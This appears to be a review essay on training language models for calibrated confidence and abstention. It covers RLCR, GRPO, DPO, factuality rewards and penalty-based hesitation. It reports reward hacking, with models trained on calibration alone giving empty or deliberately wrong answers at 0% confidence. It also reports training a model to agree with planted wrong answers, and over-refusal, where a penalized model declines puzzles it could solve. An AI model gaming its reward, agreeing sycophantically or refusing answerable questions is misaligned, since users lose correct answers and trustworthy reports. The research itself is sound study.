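A reward based only on correctness doesn't depend on human preferences, but in theory it still favors certainty. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, tested such a reward on Qwen3-8B with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). This algorithm samples several answers to each question (here, eight) and raises the probability of those that score above the group's average. They trained the model on mathematics problems and tested it on five sets, from the fairly easy MATH-500 to AIME, a hard American competition.

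| Qwen3-8B | Confidence measure | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | Token probability | 49.0% | 0.311 | 0.796 |
| After GRPO | Token probability | 60.4% | 0.248 | 0.749 |
| Before | Stated | 46.4% | 0.435 | 0.609 |
| After GRPO | Stated | 57.4% | 0.372 | 0.532 |

ECE improved on both measures because accuracy rose by 11 points. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence must also have risen by about five points on each measure. Discrimination got worse on both, leaving stated confidence barely better than chance at separating correct answers from incorrect ones. Damani and colleagues' correctness-only run followed the same pattern.

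Ma and colleagues instead emphasize two other signs of damage. During training, average confidence on AIME 2024 rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Positive calibration error, which they define as the part of ECE that comes from overconfident bins, rose from 0.312 to 0.362 when confidence was measured by token probability.

Neither figure fits well with the rest. ECE can't be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy. With 98% confidence and 42.5% accuracy, it would be at least 0.55, but the reported value for AIME 2024 is 0.370, so the training curve probably uses a different confidence score. The reported positive calibration error exceeds ECE, which is impossible under the printed definition. For stated confidence, positive calibration error also fell, from 0.426 to 0.363. The drop in AUROC is more dependable evidence of harm.

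### Do accuracy and calibration conflict?

Ma and colleagues argue that the two goals pull an overconfident model in opposite directions. Let R be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let φ be the confidence attached to an answer. Let c be the average confidence, a the accuracy, and ℓ the penalty for a mismatch between them. The inner product of the two gradients is negative when a step that improves one goal harms the other. They derive

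inner product = −(slope of ℓ as c rises) × Cov(R, φ)

For an overconfident model, the slope is positive because more confidence widens the mismatch. They assume that right answers tend to have higher confidence, which makes the covariance positive too. Producing more right answers then also means producing more confident ones, which raises the average confidence of a model that is already overconfident.

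The derivation holds accuracy fixed inside the penalty, even though the training step raises it. If ℓ is (c − a)² and both quantities can move, the result is

inner product = 2(c − a) × [Var(R) − Cov(R, φ)]

The covariance equals Var(R) times the difference in average confidence between right and wrong answers. That difference is at most 1, so the bracket is never negative and the conflict disappears.

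Suppose a model has 95% confidence in its right answers and 85% in its wrong ones, and is right 60% of the time. Its average confidence is 91%, which is 31 points above its accuracy. If training raises accuracy to 70% without changing those two confidence levels, average confidence rises to 92% and the gap shrinks to 22 points.

In practice, training makes the model more confident in the answers it already favors. This can damage calibration even if the goals of truthfulness and calibration do not conflict.

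The proposed remedy, decoupled calibration policy optimization (DCPO), has the model write its answer, then a marker, then a numerical confidence. It rewards the answer's tokens only for correctness and the confidence's tokens only for how close the number is to a target. That target combines the correctness of the answer with the share of correct answers in its group.

DCPO reached 60.8% accuracy with an ECE of 0.128. In the same tests, Damani and colleagues' method, which combines accuracy and calibration in one reward, had a similar ECE of 0.139 but an accuracy of 56.5%. When Ma and colleagues removed the separation of rewards from DCPO, accuracy fell to 57.3% and ECE roughly doubled to 0.258. Separating the rewards therefore helped in practice, whether or not the proof holds.

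They also trained a small classifier to predict errors after GRPO, and its AUROC was only 0.575. They conclude that reinforcement learning had distorted the model's internal representation. But this result is weak evidence about what the activations still contain, because the classifier was given statistics about token probabilities, not activations. It also did worse than the plain token probability, which had an AUROC of 0.749.

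### Three objectives on the same data

The most direct comparison of objectives comes from Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct in three ways on identical data, for 1,600 steps each. Four of their seven tasks have a fixed set of labels, and confidence there is the probability of the chosen label divided by the total for all the labels. For the other three, the model answers and then judges whether its answer is correct:

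confidence = p(Yes) ÷ [p(Yes) + p(No)]

| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

ECE fell in all three runs. With GRPO it fell by 0.028 while accuracy rose by 2.4 points, so higher accuracy can account for nearly all of the improvement. With DPO, the gain in accuracy can account for about two thirds of the drop. Supervised fine-tuning lowered ECE by 0.129, far more than its 3.8-point gain in accuracy could explain.

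GRPO left average AUROC unchanged and DPO lowered it by only 0.021, although Xie and colleagues write that both made confidence less reliable. The damage was concentrated in particular tasks. On GSM8K's mathematics problems, DPO reduced AUROC from 0.773 to 0.629 even as ECE improved from 0.069 to 0.047. Qwen3-4B-Instruct had already been through GRPO during its original training, so the experiment doesn't measure the effect of a first round of reinforcement learning. In this experiment, supervised fine-tuning repaired calibration and further reinforcement learning did not.

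That success is partly due to the training data, which included both the questions and the yes-or-no judgments, so the supervised run was minimizing the log score of the model's confidence in its own answers. Ordinary fine-tuning on correct answers, without those judgments, might improve self-evaluation less.

Better calibration made the model's confidence more useful for deciding when to look up documents. Xie and colleagues had the model look up documents for a TriviaQA question whenever its confidence was below a threshold. When they raised the threshold from 10% to 90%, the starting model went from looking up 25% of the questions to only 31%, because most of its confidences were near 0% or 100%. After supervised fine-tuning, the same change increased the share from 2% to 84%. At a threshold of 70%, the model looked up 58% of the questions and got 95% of the accuracy gain from looking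 up all of them.

### Training for factuality

Some developers reward factual accuracy in longer texts, such as biographies. An early example, *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (2023), sampled several responses to each prompt, ranked them in pairs and trained on the pairs with DPO. One version ranked responses by checking their claims against reference texts. The other used only the model's own confidence, so a confident error could count in a response's favor. The evaluation counted correct and incorrect facts. *Mask-DPO* (2025) refined this method by training only on the true sentences in preferred responses and the false sentences in rejected ones. Its evaluation also used factuality scores.

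It is uncertain how well such training improves factuality. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce five later methods and could not fully reproduce any. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with each one. None did significantly better than the untrained model, apart from two small exceptions in long-form writing, one of which was an artifact of one-word answers. The table shows the results on 1,000 SimpleQA questions. The share of wrong answers is calculated from their accuracy and abstention rates.

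| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.4% | 15.4% | 81.2% |
| FLAME | 3.2% | 11.7% | 85.1% |
| FactAlign | 3.2% | 15.5% | 81.3% |
| KnowRL | 3.2% | 14.6% | 82.2% |
| FactGRPO | 5.2% | 53.4% | 41.4% |
| FAITH | 4.9% | 95.1% | 0% |

FactGRPO gained 1.8 points of accuracy, but its wrong answers more than tripled. Anyone using abstention as a sign of doubt would have lost most of that signal. On TruthfulQA, however, the same model abstained more often, with its rate rising from 11% to 37%.

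These tests are hard and may be unfair to the methods. Amatya and colleagues trained each method once, with small add-on weights and smaller budgets than the original work. When they tried to reproduce FactGRPO in its original setting, they ran a tenth of the published training.

In *Only Say What You Know*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) got more varied results from a similar reward. They scored responses with VeriScore, which combines the share of claims that search results support with the number of supported claims. Reinforcement learning on this score changed the average across five tests from 60.6 to 59.9 for Qwen3-4B, from 67.5 to 69.2 for Qwen3-14B, and from 61.5 to 68.0 for Llama-3.1-8B. Their method, which teaches the model to label each reasoning step as reliable or unreliable, did better on all the models. The paper emphasizes calibration, but its main comparison is still based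 on the number of supported claims.

Work on factuality mostly measures how many claims are true, while the experiments that measure calibration reward preferences or correct short answers. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) brings the two closer by first training a model to attach calibrated confidence to its claims, then rewarding factuality. Each true claim adds 1 − ε to the reward and each false one subtracts ε, so adding a claim raises the expected reward only if its chance of being true is above ε. To protect the earlier calibration, the factuality reward does not act on the tokens that state confidence. This protects it only partly, because training the other tokens changes the same weights.

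### Rewarding agreement instead of truth

If optimization itself causes overconfidence, a reward for false answers might damage calibration as much as a reward for true ones. Sahoo trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO to agree with wrong answers planted in the prompt. The reward was +1 for agreement, −1 for contradiction and +0.2 for hedging, with a bonus of up to 0.5 for confident wording. Sahoo also trained a control model by supervised fine-tuning on correct TriviaQA answers.

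Despite its title, *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* found no clear effect on calibration from training a model to agree. On 1,000 MMLU questions, ECE based on option probabilities was 0.097 for the starting model, 0.099 for the control and 0.103 for the model trained to agree. The last model did not differ significantly from either of the other two (p = 0.38 and 0.41).

Sahoo's experiment also doesn't show that rewarding agreement is harmless. Before training, the model corrected the planted answer in two of three sampled prompts. Sahoo used one 8-billion-parameter model and a short run of 750 steps. The bonus rewarded confident words, but the test measured the probabilities of the letters A to D, and training could change the model's wording without much affecting those probabilities.

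Sahoo also recalibrated all three models with a method that can adjust each option separately. Afterward, the ECE was 0.060 for the starting model, 0.042 for the model trained to agree, and 0.037 for the control. Sahoo interprets the small gap between the last two as a lasting effect of the reward. But the model trained to agree still had a lower ECE than the starting model, so the comparison doesn't show damage that recalibration cannot repair.

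### Why some "base" models look overconfident

Ma and colleagues found overconfidence in every model they called a base model, with ECE above 0.3 on competition mathematics. The earlier studies that found base models well calibrated measured something different, so the results don't necessarily conflict.

| Study | Model before the experiment | Test | Confidence measure | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
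| Hu and colleagues | Seven base models | MMLU-Pro | Option probability | 0.02–0.07 |
| Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues | Six base models | MMLU | Stated percentage | 0.39 |
| Sahoo | Qwen3-8B | MMLU | Option probability | 0.097 |
| Ma and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | MATH-500 | Token probability | 0.075 |
| Ma and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | AIME 2024 | Token probability | 0.461 |
| Ma and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | AIME 2024 | Stated | 0.534 |

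Part of the disagreement is about the word "base". In these experiments, it means the model before the new training, which may already have been through the kind of training under study. Ma and colleagues used Qwen3-8B in its non-thinking mode, which is a feature of the finished assistant, and Xie and colleagues note that the last stage of training for Qwen3 models is GRPO.

Calibration also varies by task, even with the same model and measure. Qwen3-8B's ECE, measured from token probabilities, was six times as high on AIME 2024 as on MATH-500, and its accuracy was 27.5% compared with 84.7%. Its confidence was lower on the harder problems, but not nearly low enough to match its accuracy. The theory of Nakkiran and colleagues does not predict calibration here, because the model reasons before it answers.

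Reasoning also changes what a token probability measures. Once a model has written out a solution, that solution almost determines the final number, so the number's probability can be close to 1 even if another attempt would have produced a different answer. Agreement among sampled answers includes this variation between attempts, which may help explain why Nakkiran and colleagues found underconfidence instead.

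The evidence that base models are calibrated is strong when the model has had no post-training, it answers directly, and researchers measure its confidence from option probabilities or repeated samples rather than from a number it states. An experiment that starts with an assistant solving competition problems can show how further training changes the assistant's confidence, but not how well calibrated its base model was.

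## Experiments that reward stated doubt

A reward based only on correctness gives the same score to "15 June" and "15 June, 40% sure", so it doesn't train a model to state how sure it is. Some researchers have changed the reward to also score the model's stated confidence, and others have changed it to score "I don't know" above a wrong answer.

### A reward for an honest number

Damani and colleagues train a model to write out its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what could be wrong with the answer, and a confidence between 0 and 1. They call the method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). If p is the stated confidence, and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then

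reward = y − (p − y)²

The reward gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong one, then subtracts the Brier score of the stated confidence. At full confidence, a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong answer scores −1, while any answer given at zero confidence scores 0.

A model might try to exploit the second term, because it is easy to be calibrated about an answer that is certainly wrong. Asked for the capital of France, "Rome, 0% confident" has a perfect Brier score. Damani and colleagues prove that this never beats an honest attempt. Suppose an answer has probability q of being right. The first term doesn't depend on the stated confidence, and the Brier score is proper, so the best report is p = q. The expected reward is then

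q − q(1 − q) = q²

The average reward rises with q, the probability that the answer is right, so the best policy is to give the answer most likely to be right and state its actual probability. An answer with no chance of being right, such as "Rome", earns nothing, while one with a 10% chance earns 0.01 on average.

As a side effect of the square, RLCR rewards improvement less than a correctness-only reward does on questions the model usually gets wrong, and more on questions it usually gets right. Raising the chance of being right from 10% to 20% adds 0.03 to the expected reward, while raising it from 80% to 90% adds 0.17. Under a correctness-only reward, either improvement adds 0.10.

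The proof also needs a large enough reward for correctness, which for the Brier score means at least one point. If a right answer earned only half a point, the expected reward for an honest report would be q² − q/2, which is negative whenever q is below 50%. On hard questions, the model would then do better by giving a deliberately wrong answer.

No finite reward prevents it for the log score. With one point for a right answer, an honest report earns on average

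q + q log q + (1 − q) log(1 − q)

The expected reward is −0.31 when the answer has a 30% chance of being correct and −0.19 when it has a 50% chance, and it becomes positive only at about 65%. Below that point, the model does better by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. A larger reward for correctness lowers the break-even point, but never to zero.

Damani and colleagues used a guessing game to demonstrate the problem. They gave a model up to five draws from five options with unknown probabilities and had it predict the next draw. It could also answer "−1", which was always wrong. Trained with the Brier score, the model predicted 34.4% of draws correctly, with an ECE of 0.02. Trained with the log score, it learned to answer "−1" with 0% confidence nearly every time, which gave it perfect calibration but no correct answers. The log score did not cause this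 collapse on ordinary questions, where accuracy was 59.5%, compared with 62.1% for the Brier score.

### What RLCR did to accuracy and calibration

The main experiment used HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. Damani and colleagues removed one of the two necessary paragraphs from a third of the training questions and both from another third, to make those questions uncertain. They tested the models on ordinary HotpotQA questions and on six other sets covering trivia, science, mathematics and common sense. All the models in the table started from the base model Qwen2.5-7B.

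| Training | Confidence measure | HotpotQA accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Other tasks: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Stated | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness only | Stated | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness only | Token probability | 63.0% | 0.36 | 0.72 | 53.9% | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Correctness only | Linear probe | 63.0% | 0.10 | 0.55 | 53.9% | 0.38 | 0.53 |
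| Correctness only | Separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | Stated | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

On HotpotQA, RLCR lowered accuracy by less than one point and nearly eliminated the calibration error. The model used the whole range of confidence, and its AUROC rose to 0.69. A model could also get a low ECE by stating 62% every time, but its Brier score would be about 0.235, compared with 0.21 for the RLCR model, so the RLCR model's stated confidence was modestly more informative.

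On the other tasks, as on HotpotQA, the correctness-only model had an ECE equal to its error rate and an AUROC of 0.50. Its ECE was 0.46, higher than the base model's 0.40, although its accuracy had barely changed.

That rise may not be evidence of damage, because a difference in prompts could account for all of it. The base model's prompt told it to analyze its confidence before answering. The correctness-only model had never learned to state a confidence, so the researchers added a sentence asking for one after its answer. When they instead had it analyze its uncertainty first, its ECE on the other tasks was 0.39, about the same as the base model's.

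The analysis step can't account for RLCR's advantage. Without that step, the RLCR model's ECE was 0.09 on HotpotQA and 0.26 elsewhere, while the correctness-only model's was 0.34 and 0.39 even with it.

On HotpotQA, the average probability of the correctness-only model's answer tokens had an AUROC of 0.72, slightly better than RLCR's stated confidence. Correctness-only training had therefore left a useful internal signal that was absent from the model's stated confidence. The signal was badly scaled, with an ECE of 0.36, but relabeling the probabilities can fix that. It was also weaker on the other tasks, where its AUROC was 0.60, compared with 0.68 for RLCR. The linear probe did much worse than the token probabilities on HotpotQA, but it read only the final layer, so its poor result is only weak evidence about the rest of the network.

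Results on mathematics were similar. After training on 15,000 problems, the correctness-only model and RLCR had nearly equal accuracy (72.9% and 72.7%), but RLCR's ECE was 0.10, compared with 0.26 for the correctness-only model. Starting RLCR with 500 worked examples of uncertainty analysis improved AUROC from 0.67 to 0.78, but accuracy on other subjects was 43.8%, compared with 50.9% for plain RLCR. The version with worked examples often found the right answer while reasoning and then wrote an unrelated number as its final answer. Adding a warning against this to the prompt raised its accuracy to 49.8%.

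The size of the benefit depends on the model. For Qwen3-8B, RLCR lowered ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.36 to 0.23 and raised AUROC from 0.53 to 0.58. Even Qwen2.5-7B had a high ECE on unfamiliar tasks, at 0.21. When that model gave several incompatible answers to the same unfamiliar question, its confidences in them often added up to more than 100%.

### Rewarding calibration alone

Damani and colleagues also tried removing the point for correctness by taking the correctness-only model and training it further on the Brier score alone. The model learned to use the loophole that the theorem closes, giving empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence, and its accuracy fell to zero.

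In another run, they applied the Brier reward only to the analysis and the stated confidence, so that it could not directly change the answers. Accuracy held at 62.0% and ECE fell to 0.08, but AUROC was only 0.53. A model would get the same Brier score, 0.24, by stating 62% every time, so the training had taught the model its approximate overall accuracy but almost nothing about which answers were right. They suspect that correctness-only training had made the model a poor starting point.

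*ConfTuner*, by Li and colleagues, had more success with training confined to the confidence, starting from ordinary assistants. It is supervised fine-tuning, so no sampling of the confidence is necessary. The model answers, and the researchers read off the probability qᵢ that it assigns to stating each whole percentage i from 0 to 100. The loss is

Σ qᵢ(y − i/100)²

The loss is the average Brier score the model would get if it sampled its stated confidence many times. Because the loss is linear in the probabilities qᵢ, it is lowest when all the probability is on one number, the percentage closest to the true chance of being right. A model that is right two times in three should therefore always say 67%.

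Li and colleagues trained three assistants on HotpotQA and measured stated confidence on that set and four others. Average ECE across the five fell from 0.277 to 0.108 for Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.439 to 0.188 for Ministral-8B and from 0.378 to 0.287 for Qwen2.5-7B. However, the Qwen model's ECE stayed at 0.130 on the mathematics problems of GSM8K. The training used only percentages, but it also improved AUROC when the models expressed their confidence as "high", "medium" or "low", so they had learned more than to state lower percentages.

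### From many thresholds to one number

In the theory of threshold scoring, averaging a reward for abstention over all thresholds gives the RLCR formula. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests both the threshold-based reward and its average in training.

Wu and colleagues' first version put a threshold t in each prompt, chosen at random between 0 and 1, and deducted t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. It failed because the model abstained at nearly the same rate whatever the threshold, and too often even when wrong answers carried no penalty. They blame a noisy training signal. The penalty makes this worse, because its average over all thresholds is infinite. At t = 0.99, for example, a wrong answer loses 99 points. A model that hasn't yet learned to use the threshold therefore scores best by never answering.

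Their second version uses the average over thresholds, which is exactly the RLCR reward if every threshold counts equally. The model states its confidence, and whoever uses the answer chooses the threshold. Giving extra weight to thresholds near 0 and 1 produces a log score with confidence limited to between a small ε and 1 − ε. This limit also caps the penalty, so the model isn't rewarded for deliberately wrong answers. In Damani and colleagues' terms, the reward for correctness has to be at least log[(1 − ε)/ε] times the weight on the log score, or about 4.6 times for ε = 0.01, and the averaging gives exactly that amount.

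Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on mathematics and tested it on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard problems. They measured calibration with smooth ECE, which replaces ECE's bins with a smoothed curve.

| Model | Confidence measure | Accuracy | Smooth ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Stated | 29.1% | 0.632 | 0.715 |
| Correctness only | Stated | 36.1% | 0.560 | 0.786 |
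| Brier reward | Stated | 39.5% | 0.177 | 0.902 |
| Limited log reward | Stated | 36.4% | 0.174 | 0.854 |
| Correctness only | Critic | 38.7% | 0.061 | 0.881 |
| GPT-5 | Stated | 68.0% | 0.160 | 0.706 |

The Brier reward greatly improved both calibration and discrimination without reducing accuracy. The trained 4-billion-parameter model separated its right answers from its wrong ones much better than GPT-5 did. However, the two had similar calibration errors, and GPT-5 solved far more problems.

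Correctness-only training evidently doesn't always make stated confidence worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Damani's and Ma's groups both found that it did, but in this run AUROC, which measures that separation, rose from 0.715 to 0.786. It also rose on two years of the AIME competition. Average stated confidence seems to have stayed at about 92% throughout, so the lower ECE came from higher accuracy.

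The critic is a second network that PPO, the training algorithm, uses to predict the reward. Because it learns by minimizing squared error against rewards of 0 and 1, its prediction for a finished answer estimates the chance that the answer is right. This estimate was the best-calibrated measure on BeyondAIME, and ordinary correctness-only training already produces it. However, the model's own statements did not reflect the critic's estimate.

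After Brier training on mathematics, the model was still overconfident on the short factual questions of SimpleQA. Its AUROC rose from 0.561 to 0.704, so some of its skill at judging answers had transferred. Its smooth ECE fell from 0.821 to 0.459, which Wu and colleagues describe as on a par with Grok-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, although Grok-4's was 0.307. The model answered only 5.8% of the questions correctly, so an error of 0.459 implies that it typically claimed about a 50% chance of being right. The critic's error was larger, at 0.665.

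In another experiment, models learned to attach a confidence to each step of a solution, although the training only checked whether the final answer was right. One version multiplied the step confidences to get the overall confidence. Ten steps at 80% each multiply to 11%, so a model can seem suitably doubtful about a wrong solution while being too confident in every step. Another version used the lowest step confidence instead, which pushes the model to find the weakest step. For individual steps, this raised AUROC to 0.788, compared with 0.741 for multiplication and 0.617 before training.

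### Asking for abstention without training it

Many applications need the model to decide whether to answer more than they need a confidence score. The simplest approach is to tell the model the penalty for a mistake and let it decline. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) tried this in *Honesty over Accuracy* on 11 models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. The prompt said that a right answer would earn one point, "I don't know" would earn nothing, and an error would lose 1, 5, 25 or 100 points.

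At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only when it is more than 99% confident. A model that answers everything and is right 90% of the time averages −9.1 points per question, so it would score higher by never answering. Yet the models almost never abstained on GSM8K at any penalty. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, the 11 models didn't abstain once in about 70,000 answers.

The models did respond to the penalty on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions. GPT-4o's abstention rate there rose from 4.9% with no stated penalty to 20.8% at a penalty of 100, and DeepSeek's chat model went from 1.6% to 10.9%. Mohamadi and colleagues' description of these models as blind to penalties is therefore too strong. On an easier test, a model that was more than 99% confident in all its answers would also answer everything, even if it took the penalty fully into account, so its abstention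 rate alone can't show whether it is overconfident or ignoring the penalty.

In at least one transcript, a model failed to act on a doubt it had expressed. When asked about two people's salaries with a penalty of 5, DeepSeek-V3 noted that the question was ambiguous and wrote that "I don't know" was the safest reply, but then gave a number anyway, which was wrong. Newer models that Kalai's group tested abstained more as the stated threshold rose, though still too rarely.

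### Training a model to decline

Early work used examples to train models to abstain. *R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) fine-tuned a model to add that it was sure when its original answer had been correct and unsure when it had been wrong. *Alignment for Honesty* (Yang, Chern and colleagues, 2023) fine-tuned models to decline questions they couldn't answer, and separately measured how often they then declined questions they could answer.

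Fixed training examples can become wrong because the right label depends on what the model knows, which changes during training. Yona and colleagues call this the bootstrapping paradox. An example that teaches the model to say "I don't know" trains false doubt if the model has since learned the fact. Reinforcement learning largely avoids this problem because it scores the current model's answers.

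Mohamadi and colleagues call their version Reinforced Hesitation. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses L points, so answering has a positive expected score only when the model's confidence is above L/(1 + L). They trained a separate model for each penalty. The table gives results for Qwen3.5-4B on 2,538 hard competition problems from MATH, with 16 attempts at each.

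| Penalty L | Threshold | Right | Abstained | Wrong | Accuracy when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 88.5% | 0.1% | 11.4% | 88.6% |
| 1 | 50% | 87.6% | 6.1% | 6.3% | 93.3% |
| 2 | 67% | 85.8% | 8.2% | 6.1% | 93.4% |
| 5 | 83% | 81.8% | 13.0% | 5.2% | 94.0% |
| 10 | 91% | 62.9% | 34.4% | 2.8% | 95.8% |

Avoiding errors sacrifices more right answers as the penalty rises. Raising the penalty from 0 to 1 removed nearly half of the wrong answers and lowered the share of right answers by less than one percentage point. Raising it from 5 to 10 cut wrong answers by another 2.5 percentage points but right answers by 19, a loss of more than seven right answers for each error avoided. This still improves the score when each error loses ten points.

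Very high penalties can stop a model from learning. In a second experiment, the smaller Qwen3-1.7B solved puzzles about islanders who either always lie or always tell the truth. With a penalty of 10, it for a time declined 97% of the easy puzzles, then later only about 10%, while it continued to decline most of the hard ones. With a penalty of 20, it ended up declining everything. This is likely because the training algorithm, a variant of GRPO, learns nothing from a question when every attempt at it gets the same score.

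A single model that adjusts to the penalty in its prompt would be more convenient than a separate model for each penalty. Mohamadi and colleagues trained one on penalties drawn at random from the five in the table. This worked a little better than Wu and colleagues' training with random thresholds, but the model's abstention rate varied by only 8 percentage points across the penalties, compared with 34 for the separate models. A model trained on the average penalty of 3.6 did slightly better than the one trained on random penalties.

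### Signs of over-refusal

Abstaining on a question that the model could have answered isn't necessarily a mistake. Compared with the unpenalized model, the one trained with a penalty of 10 lost 25.6 points of right answers and avoided 8.7 points of wrong ones, so about three in four of its abstentions replaced a right answer. But its reward favored abstaining whenever the chance of being right was below 91%, and the chance on these questions was only about 75%.

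Mohamadi and colleagues list five puzzles that the unpenalized model usually solved and the model with a penalty of 10 usually declined. The unpenalized model solved two of them 86% and 88% of the time, so declining those was correct under the reward. It solved the other three 98% to 100% of the time, so the penalized model was over-refusing when it declined them in 69% to 78% of attempts. In one case, the penalized model followed the same reasoning as the unpenalized one almost to the solution, then gave up, citing the time it had spent and the puzzle's complexity.

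Low penalties can cause over-refusal too. With a penalty of 1, the threshold for answering is 50%. The model still declined one puzzle in 53% of attempts, although the unpenalized model solved it 84% of the time. These are selected examples, so they don't show how common the problem is.

When the puzzle model trained with a penalty of 1 said "I don't know", the researchers repeated the question until it answered, up to 64 attempts in all. Its abstentions fell from 19.5% to 0.5%, and its right answers rose from 77.5% to 92.5%, so about four in five abstentions became right answers. For this model, an abstention often meant that one attempt at the reasoning had failed, not that it couldn't solve the puzzle.

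### A trained decision or a stated number

A model with calibrated confidence can be used under any penalty, because its users can apply any confidence threshold. Mohamadi and colleagues compared this approach with their specialized models by training an RLCR model on the same mathematics problems.

| Penalty L | RLCR: right | Wrong | Abstained | Specialized: right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
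| 1 | 87.3% | 7.4% | 5.3% | 87.6% | 6.3% | 6.1% |
| 2 | 80.9% | 5.8% | 13.2% | 85.8% | 6.1% | 8.2% |
| 5 | 80.9% | 5.8% | 13.3% | 81.8% | 5.2% | 13.0% |
| 10 | 42.7% | 2.6% | 54.7% | 62.9% | 2.8% | 34.4% |

The two approaches perform similarly at low penalties. At a penalty of 10, the specialized model gives right answers 20 points more often, with nearly the same number of errors.

Part of the difference comes from small errors in RLCR's calibration. Its results are almost identical at thresholds of 67% and 83%, so it rarely states a confidence between them. Raising the threshold from 83% to 91% discards 41% of all its answers. Those answers were right about 92% of the time, so RLCR was slightly underconfident about them, and they were just accurate enough to keep. Keeping them would close about a third of the gap in score at a penalty of 10. The rest of the gap suggests that training directly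 for one decision has an advantage when errors are heavily penalized. The drawback is that a model trained for a single threshold gives readers no confidence figure.

### What weak discrimination costs

Abstention works only as well as the model can tell its right answers from its wrong ones, whether the threshold comes from training or from the user. Yona and colleagues estimated that cutting errors from 25% to 5% would mean losing 52% of right answers. They based this estimate on a simulated model with an AUROC of 0.71. They drew its confidence scores for right and wrong answers from two overlapping distributions, chosen to resemble the reliability diagrams that Nakkiran's group had published, and then recalibrated the scores.

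We can calculate the effect of other targets from the distributions. If the model declines everything with an original score below c, it loses a fraction c^1.8 of its right answers and keeps a fraction (1 − c)^1.3 of its wrong ones.

| Wrong answers, share of all questions | Right answers lost | Share of given answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0% | 25% |
| 20% | 4% | 22% |
| 15% | 13% | 19% |
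| 10% | 29% | 16% |
| 5% | 54% | 13% |

(The formula gives 54% in the last row, close to the 52% from the simulated data.)

As in the experiment on MATH, the model can avoid its first errors by declining few right answers, but avoiding later ones means declining many more. The error rate among the answers it gives, in the last column, is less encouraging than the headline figure because the 5% target is a share of all questions. After declining more than half of its right answers, the model is still wrong about one time in eight when it answers.

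Yona and colleagues estimate that the loss of right answers at the 5% target becomes negligible only at an AUROC of 0.95 or more. They conjecture that models may never separate their right answers from their wrong ones that well on obscure facts. They think most gains in factual accuracy have come from models learning more facts, with little improvement in detecting gaps in their knowledge. They point to tests on SimpleQA Verified, a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA, where no model came close to combining few errors with few refusals. Models either answered nearly everything and made many errors, or made fewer errors by refusing many questions.

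The conjecture is about recalling facts without a search engine, and mathematics may be easier. The Brier-trained model of Wu and colleagues had an AUROC of about 0.95 on both years of AIME. Its AUROC on SimpleQA was 0.70, almost exactly the value in the simulation.

Any model can make fewer errors by declining more questions, so Yona and colleagues recommend comparing the number of right answers at the same error rate. By that measure, Reinforced Hesitation with a penalty of 10 does better than RLCR.

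### Hedging instead of declining

Yona and colleagues propose that models give uncertain answers and state the uncertainty in words. Suppose a calibrated model assigns 60% confidence to each of 100 answers. Declining to give any of them avoids 40 errors but withholds 60 right answers. Giving them all with a suitable hedge keeps the right answers and warns the reader that any of the 100 could be wrong.

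They aim for faithful confidence, which means that a model's hedges match its internal confidence. They argue that this is more achievable than knowing which answers are true, because everything needed to check the match is inside the model. Current models fall far short, typically scoring between 0.5 and 0.7 on a scale where 0.5 means that the wording has no connection with internal confidence and 1 means a perfect match.

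Readers can't use hedges to spot errors that the model makes consistently. Yona and colleagues call these "honest mistakes" and leave them to be fixed by improving the model's knowledge. Such mistakes may be common after post-training, since the assistants that Huang's group tested repeated most of their confident errors when asked again.

Hedging also doesn't improve discrimination. A reader who sees 100 answers marked 60% still can't tell which 60 are right. But each reader can decide whether 60% is good enough, which they couldn't do if the model refused to answer. Someone who needs nearly every answer to be right will discard all 100 and lose as much as if the model had refused. Hedging therefore lets the reader, rather than the developer, choose the tradeoff between errors and lost answers, although Yona and colleagues write that the tradeoff "dissolves".

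The researchers answer three objections, one of which is that work on hedging could distract from teaching models more facts. They regard the two as complementary, and developers already have strong reasons to teach models more facts.

Another objection is that users prefer decisive answers. The paper replies that its proposal covers factual claims, not creative writing, and that a model can flag a single date or line of code without hedging everything around it. This addresses users' annoyance at hedging, but if raters still prefer the unhedged reply, preference training will keep removing the hedge.

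The third objection is that models may already represent the truth internally, so better probes could separate right answers from wrong ones and let models abstain without withholding many right answers. Yona and colleagues think it is worth looking for such a representation, but they doubt that a single one covers every obscure fact, since existing probes often fail on new kinds of question.

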